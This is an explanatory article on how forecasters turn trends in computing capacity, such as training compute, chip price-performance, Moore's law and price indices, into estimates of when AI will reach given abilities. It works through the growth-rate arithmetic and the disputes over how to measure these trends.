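# Computing-capacity trends as inputs to AI timeline forecasts

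## The arithmetic behind a compute-based forecast

A compute-based forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability by extending a trend in computing capacity. The forecaster estimates how much calculation, or "compute", an AI system with that ability would need (its "compute requirement"). The forecaster then finds out how much compute developers can use today and how fast that amount is growing, and works out the year in which it will exceed the requirement. Some forecasters ask about AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and others about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

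The method is older than today's AI systems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based forecasts on long curves of computing progress, which the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of transformative AI uses the same method, comparing how much compute is required with how much is affordable.

### Why forecasters use compute

One reason to base forecasts on compute is that people have measured it for a long time. Records of components per chip go back to 1959. The database behind *AI scaling*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 on. Nobody has a comparable series for the quality of training data or of researchers' ideas. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* describes compute as probably the easiest input to AI progress to quantify.

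A long record of compute growth is of little use to a forecast unless ability rises with compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. Training compute (the calculation used to train a model) accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models of each period. It accounted for only 32% of the variation across all 809 models, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how much performance they got from their compute. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to the frontier, which timeline forecasts are usually about, but a poor guide to an individual model.

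Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of ability. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates. Any two quantities that grow steadily will look related, so the more telling test held algorithms constant by comparing versions within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, that differ mainly in compute. Within these families, the time horizon rose regularly with compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of these horizons from other benchmarks and do not regard the result as decisive.

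### Units and logarithmic charts

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a quantity of computation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs it, in operations per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the quantity to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle.

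Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would take nearly 16,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such chips would take 58 days at full speed, or about six months at the one-third of full speed that Cotra assumed in her model. When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, researchers often estimate it as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

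On an ordinary chart, quantities that span so many factors of ten would lie flat along the bottom until the last few years. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year therefore makes a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. The growth rate in orders of magnitude per year is the number of factors of ten the line climbs divided by the number of years. For example, a line that climbs four factors of ten in 5.7 years rises 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which means the quantity grows fivefold each year.

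Logarithmic charts are easy to misread. A line that bends toward the horizontal shows slowing percentage growth, even if each year still adds more than the year before. Points that look close to a line may also differ from it by a large factor. If each gridline marks a factor of ten, a point a third of the way from one gridline to the next is more than double the lower value.

### Converting growth rates

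Writers state the same growth as a percentage, a factor per year, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude per year, and a forecaster has to move between them. For a quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of AI-chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. So *g* is 0.49, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. Dividing 100% by 49% would give about two years, which is too long because it ignores compounding. A quantity that grows to five times last year's level has grown by 400%, so *g* is 4 and the doubling time is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

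Sometimes the source gives a falling price instead. If the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by a fraction *d* each year, then price-performance, the computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, doubles in

ln 2 / –ln(1 – *d*) years

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected the manufacturing cost of a component to drop to a tenth within five years. That is a fall of about 37% a year, and the formula gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for components per dollar. A percentage fall in price is a larger change than the same percentage rise in what a dollar buys. If the price falls 50% a year, the amount a dollar buys doubles in one year, but if that amount grows 50% a year, it takes 1.7 years to double.

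The formula turns any price drop into a doubling time, even when the drop has little to do with technology. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore said that the price of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, had fallen 80% in a year. The formula converts that to a doubling time of 5.2 months. But memory makers had more capacity than demand required and were selling at whatever price they could get.

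For longer spans it helps to know that a factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, since 2 raised to the power 3.32 is 10. Hence:

years per factor of ten = 3.32 × doubling time

With a doubling time of two years, a tenfold increase takes 6.6 years. Applied to current rates from Epoch AI, the conversions look like this:

| Series | Factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per factor of ten |
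|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| AI-chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 |

### From a gap to a date

The core calculation takes one line:

years to threshold = doubling time × log2(compute requirement / compute available now)

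The ratio in brackets is the compute gap, and its log2 is the number of doublings needed to close it. Suppose the AI needs a million times more compute than developers can use today. A million is about 2^20, so closing the gap takes about 20 doublings. That would take about 20 years if compute doubles every year, about 40 if it doubles every two years, and about 60 if it doubles every three.

The compute requirement and the doubling time affect the forecast differently. If the requirement turns out ten times higher, the forecaster adds 3.32 doublings, which is a little over three years at the fastest of those rates and ten years at the slowest. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. With a million-fold gap, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two delays the date by as much as a requirement another million times larger would. Forecasters can therefore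 be very unsure how much compute the AI needs and still give dates within a decade or two of each other, provided they agree on a fast rate of growth and that rate stays constant, as the formula assumes.

The forecast depends heavily on which of the table's growth rates the forecaster uses. The same million-fold gap closes in under nine years at the growth rate of training compute, in about 15 at that of chip sales, and in about 35 at that of performance per dollar. All three rates describe the same industry, but they differ because developers can get more compute without getting better value for money, by spending more and running their chips for longer.

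### What available compute consists of

It is therefore useful to split the compute available for a training run into factors:

compute = spending × price-performance × duration of use

Multiplying spending in dollars by price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar and duration in seconds gives a total in FLOP. For example, a developer that spends $1 billion on chips that cost $30,000 each and perform 10^15 FLOP/s would get a little over 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Running the chips for 100 days would yield nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or about 10^26 at one-third utilization. Some forecasters, including Cotra, use the price of a FLOP instead of the price of a chip. A price per FLOP already includes the hours of use, so multiplying by duration would count the time twice.

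When a total is the product of several quantities, their yearly growth rates multiply, and the logarithms of those rates add up, which gives each quantity's share of the growth. Epoch AI used this to break down the growth in compute for the largest training runs from 2018 on. Speed per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. (Chips times speed per chip gives the same total as spending times price-performance.) The product is about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of the three. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips supplied about two-fifths of the growth, longer training a third and faster chips about a quarter.

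The split matters because the factors have different limits. Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and methods. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing compensated, the 3.6-fold product would drop to 2.4-fold, and its doubling time would lengthen from 6.4 months to 9.6. Developers might well respond by buying more chips, but spending also has a limit, which Cotra put at about 1% of the largest economy's output.

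### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. This fall in the compute needed for a fixed result is algorithmic progress, and forecasters include it by means of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year

If a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes 10^24 FLOP in 2026, efficiency has improved tenfold, so a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to a 10^27 FLOP run in 2023. The compute requirement has to be in FLOP of the same base year, or the comparison in the threshold formula is meaningless.

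If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. The million-fold gap then closes in about five years, instead of the nearly nine needed with compute growth alone.

This is also the factor that researchers know least about. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a gain of about 60-fold a year by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, methods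 shared across the field made models 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last periods of the sample, while the compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Yet the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. Efficiency seems to improve much faster for matching old results than for advancing the frontier.

A deeper problem is that the multiplication treats compute and algorithms as independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual combination gave 7.9-fold.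 They extrapolate that most of the missing efficiency came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design widens as compute grows. If that is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. They assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, and in their model halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

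Effective compute also leaves out run-time compute, which a trained model uses when it answers a question or works on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that measured performance depends on how much run-time compute evaluators allow and how they allocate it. A forecaster who ties a level of ability to training compute alone assumes some typical run-time budget, usually without saying so.

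### What Moore claimed

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, began as an observation about manufacturing cost. Many people know it as the rule that computers double in speed every 18 months, which Gordon Moore did not claim. In 1965, when he ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he wrote about how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but crowded chips fail more often, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between, which changes over time. Moore put that number at about 50 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. His trend line ran through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

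Ten years later, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth in chip complexity into factors, much as forecasters now split training compute. The complexity of the most advanced chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, mainly packing components into space that earlier designs had wasted. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without its contribution, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines, which he expected to continue, had by themselves doubled complexity every 1.7 years.

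Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that this revision was partly wrong. Moore had expected a new type of memory chip to sustain the faster pace for a few more years, but it failed commercially. The slowdown came almost at once, and chips held fewer components than he had predicted, though the two-year doubling time was right.

The 18-month figure came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who reasoned that speed would grow faster than the number of components because clock rates were rising too. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that he had never said 18 months. Closing a million-fold gap takes about 20, 30 or 40 years with doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months, so the confusion can shift a forecast by a decade in either direction. It also mixes up transistor counts and speed. *Transformative AI and Compute* shows that the two grew at roughly the same rate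 in ordinary processors until about 2005. After that, transistor counts kept climbing and speed fell behind.

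## Choosing what to measure

Transistor counts and processor speed are two of many series that a forecaster could extend, and these series grow at very different rates even within one industry. In the early 2000s, Kurzweil listed doubling times for the semiconductor industry (halving times for sizes and prices). The last two columns show how much improvement each rate implies over 20 years and how long it would take to close a million-fold compute gap.

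| Series | Doubling or halving time (years) | Change over 20 years | Years to close a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pitch of DRAM (feature size) | 5.4 | 13-fold | 108 |
| Processor clock speed | 2.7 | 170-fold | 54 |
| Transistors per Intel processor | 2.0 | 1,000-fold | 40 |
| Processor speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | 1.8 | 2,200-fold | 36 |
| Price of a transistor | 1.6 | 5,800-fold | 32 |
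| DRAM bits per dollar | 1.5 | 10,000-fold | 30 |
| Total memory bits shipped | 1.1 | 300,000-fold | 22 |

These rates can all be accurate because they measure different things. The slowest measures change in line width on a chip. The fastest measures growth in everything the memory industry sold, so it reflects sales as well as technology. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will have enough compute needs a series in the same units as the compute requirement, or one that converts into those units without much guesswork.

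### Feature size and price per transistor

Feature size is the width of the smallest detail that a factory can print on a chip. The half pitch in Kurzweil's list is half the distance from one line to the next in a memory chip's repeating pattern. A forecaster can use feature size to check whether the manufacturing process behind cheaper chips is still advancing, but it is a length, and transistors cover an area. Halving the width of every line makes room for four times as many transistors, so a half pitch that halves every 5.4 years doubles the number per square millimeter every 2.7 years.

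The step from area to cost needs one more quantity. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes it as an identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment cut the width of the smallest feature by about 30%, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7). For decades the cost of processing silicon, per unit of area, rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers (the discs on which they make chips). If that cost stays constant, a new generation every three years lowers the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and one every two years lowers it by almost 30% a year.

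Actual costs sometimes fell faster than this rule predicts and sometimes more slowly. Before 1985, DRAM prices fell faster than 20% a year, partly because designers also found ways to pack memory cells more tightly. Later, according to Intel's figures, the area per transistor shrank by only 38% per generation because the wiring between transistors had become more complex. With constant processing costs and a new generation every two years, that would lower the cost per transistor by 21% a year instead of 30%. Wafers also stopped getting larger after about 2002.

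Price per transistor avoids these conversions because it measures the cost of circuitry directly, regardless of why that cost fell. It suits questions about electronics in general, but is weaker for AI because the amount of calculation per transistor varies. Kurzweil tried to correct for this by combining price with clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. He considered the resulting measure, cost per transistor cycle, a more accurate gauge of price-performance, and it halved every 1.1 years.

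His other figures suggest that multiplying transistor count by clock speed exaggerates the growth in processor speed. If every added transistor had done useful work in every cycle, speed would have grown as much as that product, about 170,000-fold over 20 years. His series for processor speed implies 2,200-fold growth, nearly 80 times less. Designers use many transistors for storage and control circuits, which raise speed only indirectly. The comparison is rough, because the series do not cover exactly the same chips and years, and a count of instructions does not reflect the ability to handle longer numbers.

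### Instructions and FLOP/s per dollar

Calculation per dollar is a more useful measure for AI because it shows how much computing a given budget will buy. For older computers, the usual unit of calculation is MIPS. A processor's MIPS rating is its clock rate in millions of cycles per second divided by the average number of cycles that an instruction takes. But instructions differ in how much they accomplish. One machine may add two 16-bit numbers in a single instruction while another adds two 64-bit numbers.

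FLOP/s per dollar is closer than MIPS per dollar to what AI systems do, since training a neural network consists mostly of floating-point operations. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares several long series, including one in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the same dataset for both measures. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9). FLOP/s per dollar, as measured by a program that solves systems of linear equations, grew tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). At these rates, a million-fold increase would take about 34 years for MIPS per dollar and 46 years for FLOP/s per dollar.

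A forecaster whose compute requirement is in FLOP should use the second rate, even though the record for instructions is better.

### Memory, bandwidth and energy

Some questions about AI depend on memory, because a processor can only work on numbers that reach it. Memory bits per dollar affects whether a developer can afford to keep a large model ready for use. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes. However, the usual price series track ordinary DRAM. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that computers combine several kinds of memory, and that the faster kinds hold less. An AI chip needs a model's parameters in fast memory close to the processor, so a fall in the price of slower memory may not help much. Memory prices also swing with gluts and shortages.

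Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its processor. It matters most for how fast a trained model can run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, whose appendix on metrics dates from 2021, argues that chips could already process data faster than their memory and connections could supply it. If so, more bandwidth would increase useful computing even at the same FLOP/s, while more FLOP/s might add little.

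A single bandwidth figure can also be misleading, because large models are spread across many chips, and data moves much faster within a chip's own memory system than between chips. One communication benchmark counts traversed edges per second, or how quickly a machine can follow links through a large network of data. It reflects delays that FLOP/s does not, but it is hard to relate to a compute requirement.

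Energy per operation, or its inverse, FLOP/s per watt, helps estimate how much computing a data center can do with its electricity supply. It also affects chip design, because heat limits how fast a processor can work. The figure usually covers only the chip, not cooling or other equipment. It is a poor substitute for price. Flamm describes energy as the main variable cost of computing, but *Transformative AI and Compute* estimated that electricity cost little compared with buying the hardware. Halving a chip's energy per operation therefore does not halve the cost of training a model.

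### The speed of the largest machine

The speed of the largest machine may be more informative than the average cost of computing for forecasting when any single project could train a system that needs a given amount of compute. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that the speed of the fastest machine rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. That is a 4,700-fold rise, with a doubling time of 1.1 years.

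Much of this growth came from building bigger machines. The 2006 leader, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors. Supercomputers were also expensive for their speed. A stock IBM model with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 personal computer. Nordhaus says builders probably tuned their machines to the benchmark, so the rankings may overstate how fast those machines ran other programs.

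The choice between the largest machine and an affordable one can move a forecast by a decade. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity by about 2010, and personal computers to match the same estimate by around 2020.

### How Nordhaus built a price-performance series

Charts of computing per dollar over long periods combine machines that had very different uses. The economist Nordhaus assembled one of the most careful of these charts, covering 253 devices and methods, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His procedure shows how many choices go into making such a chart.

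Nordhaus first had to choose which machines to include. For the years after 1945, he could draw on technical manuals and existing collections of computer data. For the years before 1940, he found performance data on 32 technologies, but reasonably reliable price and performance figures for only 12. Estimates of the early machines' speeds differed by up to a factor of three.

He then needed a common measure of performance. Early calculators mostly added, so for them he relied on addition time. For later machines he used formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handled. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is:

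computing power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

A machine scores higher if it has more memory, handles longer numbers or calculates faster, and the speed of addition counts seven times as much as the speed of multiplication. For modern computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are sets of test programs. One of these, SPEC2000, included programs for chess, word processing, image recognition and quantum physics.

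He chained these measures into a single index in which a person calculating by hand scores 1. Chaining rescales each measure to agree with the next, so errors could build up over many links. As a check, he had a personal computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, and by the chained index it was 410 billion times as powerful. The two figures are close for so large a change, though the check covers only basic arithmetic.

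Nordhaus then calculated cost by spreading the price of each machine over its use, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, a real interest rate of 10% a year and depreciation of 10% a year. He added operating costs where he had estimates, and adjusted for inflation using the price index for gross domestic product (GDP). By this measure, computing became 7.1 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Relative to wages, it became 73 trillion times cheaper, because wages rose much faster than general prices.

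Deflating by general prices is better for working out how much compute a budget of constant purchasing power will buy. Deflating by wages is better for comparing the cost of a machine with the cost of hiring a person, which matters in forecasts of when AI will replace human labor.

Most of the gain came after about 1944, and the pace varied even after that. Nordhaus's estimates imply that computing per dollar doubled every 3.2 years in the decade from 1975 and every 0.9 years in the next decade. He reports logarithmic growth rates, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. Treating his rate for the faster decade, 74% a year, as ordinary percentage growth would incorrectly give a doubling time of 1.25 years.

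The benchmark also affects the result. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests for personal computers on the same 30 machines over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Both sets ranked the machines in much the same order, yet performance per dollar doubled every 1.8 years on one and every 2.9 years on the other. He could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose about 490-fold on his own index and about 180-fold on one made by linking successive versions of a single benchmark.

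None of these benchmarks weighted its tasks by economic importance, and all of them covered only tasks that computers of the day could do. Nordhaus thinks the second limitation makes his series understate progress, since no earlier machine could run modern programs at a reasonable cost. The series is a good record of general-purpose computing, but it is less suited to AI forecasts, because performance on addition, word processing and chess is only a rough proxy for performance on neural network calculations.

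Errors in individual data points matter less over a century than over a few years. Grace (2017), who tried to measure recent changes in computing prices for AI Impacts, found conflicting figures for the price and performance of the same kinds of hardware. She suggests that a long-term chart can still show the trend when some points are wrong by up to three orders of magnitude, because the trend covers ten or fifteen. Over a few years, errors could hide half an order of magnitude of real progress.

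### Which price to use

Speed per dollar also depends on which price is used. Suppose a manufacturer launches an AI chip at $30,000. During a shortage, resellers charge $40,000, while a company that orders 100,000 chips pays $24,000 each. The bulk buyer gets two-thirds more computing per dollar than the reseller's customer from an identical chip. At the recent 1.7-year doubling time for AI-chip performance per dollar, that difference equals about 15 months of progress.

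A forecast about the largest developers should use the prices those developers pay, which they seldom disclose. Launch prices are easier to find, but most buyers may never have paid them. Street prices fit questions about smaller buyers, but they can rise during a shortage even though the chip has not changed. A chart that uses launch prices for old chips and street prices for new ones could show a slowdown caused only by the change of source.

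The hourly price of cloud rental includes electricity, buildings, staff and the provider's profit. *Transformative AI and Compute* suggests using this price, minus the profit, to estimate costs that the purchase price leaves out. To compare renting with buying, a forecaster has to assume how long and how intensively the owner will use the chip. Under Nordhaus's assumptions, the yearly capital cost is a fifth of the purchase price, or $6,000 for a $30,000 chip. That comes to $3 an hour if the chip runs for 2,000 hours a year, or 68 cents if it runs all year, as chips in a large AI cluster nearly do. Both figures would double if the chip lost 30% of its value each year instead of 10%.

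The choice between pricing the processor and pricing the whole computer also matters, though more for the price of a single machine than for the long-term trend. Nordhaus found that in late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809, nearly four times as much. The difference covered storage, ports, software, assembly and other parts whose prices had probably fallen more slowly. He estimated that leaving out such extras would raise the annual price decline over four decades from 45% to 48%.

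### Did processor prices stop falling?

Even a well-documented list price can give a false trend. Economists disagree about how much the fall in processor prices slowed after the early 2000s. The US Producer Price Index, the official measure of what producers charge, showed a sharp slowdown. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) gives an alternative measure, which agreed closely with the official index up to 2004. For 2008 to 2013, the paper estimated that processor prices fell 43% a year, compared with 8% in the official index. At those rates, a dollar would buy 17 times as much processor quality after five years by the paper's estimate and 1.5 times as much by the official one.

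They attribute this to how the official index handled new products. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, a journalist's column on the research, describes the "matched model" method, in which government statisticians track each product's list price over time and enter every new product as a separate item. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and costs the same, the index does not fall. This caused little error as long as Intel, the dominant maker of processors, cut the prices of older chips whenever it introduced better ones. According to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER, Intel began keeping the list prices of existing chips largely unchanged in the mid-2000s. Buyers still got more for their money from new chips, but the index no longer reflected most of that gain.

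Byrne and his coauthors used a hedonic index instead. A regression relates chip prices to the chips' characteristics and year of sale. The quality-adjusted decline is the fall in price between years that remains after the regression accounts for those characteristics. The method can handle new products, but its result depends on which characteristics the regression includes.

Flamm rejects the conclusion that Intel's prices kept falling as fast as before. He thinks that result most likely comes from variables missing from the regression. He built his own hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors, using detailed chip characteristics and both retail and list prices, and found that price declines had slowed markedly. He also found slower declines for memory chips and for chips that contract manufacturers make to other companies' designs.

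Flamm found that a few characteristics explained 99% of the differences in benchmark scores between processors, but the importance of each varied widely from one benchmark to another. A single average score may therefore misrepresent what buyers value. Even a perfect measure of performance would leave out characteristics that affect the cost of making a chip. If a manufacturer dropped an expensive feature that the benchmark ignores and the price fell as a result, a regression that uses only the benchmark score would count the saving as technological progress.

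Flamm's case is stronger because it includes memory chips, whose slowdown Intel's pricing habits cannot explain. The 8% figure is still unreliable, however, because the matched-model method is flawed. The decline in processor prices probably did slow, but much less than the official index suggested.

The dispute is about a type of chip that matters less for AI than it used to. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took newer types of chip and cloud computing into account and estimated that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, slowing only from the mid-2010s. A forecaster who applied a processor price index to AI hardware would miss the move to those newer chips.

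### Number formats and achieved speed

AI chips raise a further problem because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and move faster, and a chip can process more of them at once. Neural networks tolerate a lot of imprecision, so chip designers have added circuits that multiply these shorter numbers very quickly.

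*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites earlier research showing that the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Specialized features such as shorter number formats separately provided up to another tenfold improvement.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, shows how large the differences can be. Its approximate peak speeds are:

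| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Multiple of 32-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 7.5 × 10^13 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 2.25 × 10^15 | 30 |
| 8 bits | 4.5 × 10^15 | 60 |
| 4 bits | 9 × 10^15 | 120 |

From 16 bits down, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The speedup from 32 bits to 16 is much larger because the 16-bit calculations run on the special multiplication circuits. Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit speed of 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, twice the figure in the table, for models in which half the parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip them.

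If a forecaster recorded 32-bit speeds for older chips and the advertised 4-bit speed for the B200, the last point would be 240 times higher, or almost eight doublings, than in a consistent 32-bit series. But the 32-bit series would miss a real gain, because developers now do most training with shorter numbers. The most useful series follows the format that developers used for the task at each date. It also treats the switch to shorter numbers as a one-time gain, because little room remains for further halvings after going from 32 bits to 4.

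Forecasters have to measure the compute requirement and the hardware's speed in the same kind of operation. A 4-bit speed is relevant to a requirement estimated in 16-bit operations only if developers can train the same system with 4-bit numbers and get an equally good result. Counts can also differ by a factor of two, because some writers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two.

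Peak speed is also the speed a chip would reach only if every circuit were busy all the time. In practice, processors wait for data from memory or from other chips, and software rarely divides the work perfectly. The ratio of achieved speed to peak speed is called utilization. At one-third utilization, a B200 would deliver 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and a hundred thousand of them would take 77 days to do the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training. Using the advertised 4-bit speed instead would give about three days.

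Utilization can be far lower when a chip runs a trained model. The B200 can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 100 billion bytes, all of which the chip must read to produce each token. When it serves one user at a time, it can therefore produce at most 80 tokens a second. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, two for every parameter, so the chip performs at most 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half a percent of its 8-bit peak. Serving many users together raises the total FLOP/s, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. For a single user, though, speed rises in proportion to memory bandwidth, and a higher peak FLOP/s would not increase it.

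Utilization can also distort a trend. If peak speed doubles from one generation of chips to the next while utilization falls from one-half to one-third, achieved speed rises by only a third. *Transformative AI and Compute* recommends adjusting for utilization and suggests looking at how long different systems take to train the same model. The industry group MLCommons publishes such times, but its records start only in 2017. The times reflect memory, communication, software and number format, which peak FLOP/s leaves out.

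## The dispute over bits shipped and transistor counts

Kurzweil presented two kinds of curve as evidence for a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological progress speeds itself up. The curves behave very differently, since one tracks all the memory bits or transistors the chip industry sold in a year and the other tracks the number of transistors on a single Intel processor. Tuomi, then at the European Commission's research center, argued in 2002 that Moore's law had never described the industry accurately. Kurzweil replied in 2003, and Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003) announced a debate between the two men at a Stanford conference.

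Tuomi found that transistor counts on Intel's processors had doubled every 22, 33 or 54 months, depending on the period. The dispute matters to timeline forecasts because, at those rates, a million-fold gap would take about 37, 55 or 90 years to close.

### Kurzweil's curves and their sources

The "total bits shipped" chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plots, on a logarithmic scale, the amount of memory that chip makers sold each year. He gave the doubling time for this amount as 1.1 years. *Total number of microelectronic manufactured bits*, a web page that reproduces the chart, credits an April 2004 forecast report by Steve Cullen of the market research firm In-Stat/MDR.

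In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil counted transistors instead. He put shipments at 2 × 10^9 in 1968 and just under 10^18 in 2002. By these figures, shipments grew nearly 500 million-fold in 34 years. That is about 29 doublings, or one every 1.18 years, and a growth rate of 80% a year.

These transistor figures came from an earlier edition of the same In-Stat/MDR report. The two charts share an analyst, but they count different things and use different editions, so one is not necessarily a relabeled copy of the other. Their counts do overlap, because DRAM stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. A DRAM chip with 16,384 bits adds 16,384 to the bit count and slightly more than that to the transistor count. Because the charts share an analyst and much of their content, they are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear to be.

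The data on transistors per processor are not in doubt. The source note to Kurzweil's chart, *Transistors per Microprocessor*, cites Intel's Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide, which lists the company's processors and their specifications. Tuomi used the same guide in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed about which chips to plot and how regular a trend must be to count as a law.

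### Shifting definitions

Tuomi's first complaint was that "Moore's law" had meant several different things. Moore described the chips with the lowest cost per component in 1965 and the most complex chips in 1975, and in a 1979 article he labeled the curve a limit. Most of the Intel chips on that 1979 chart had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit. Others later applied the law to processing power, whole computers and prices.

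Mollick found that the type of chip plotted on Moore's curve also changed. Memory chips consist of one small cell repeated many times, which makes them easy to design and to pack tightly. By the early 1980s, people in the industry treated the curve as a rule about memory, and the charts no longer included microprocessors, which would have fallen below it. Mollick concludes that the law looked accurate because its proponents kept revising it.

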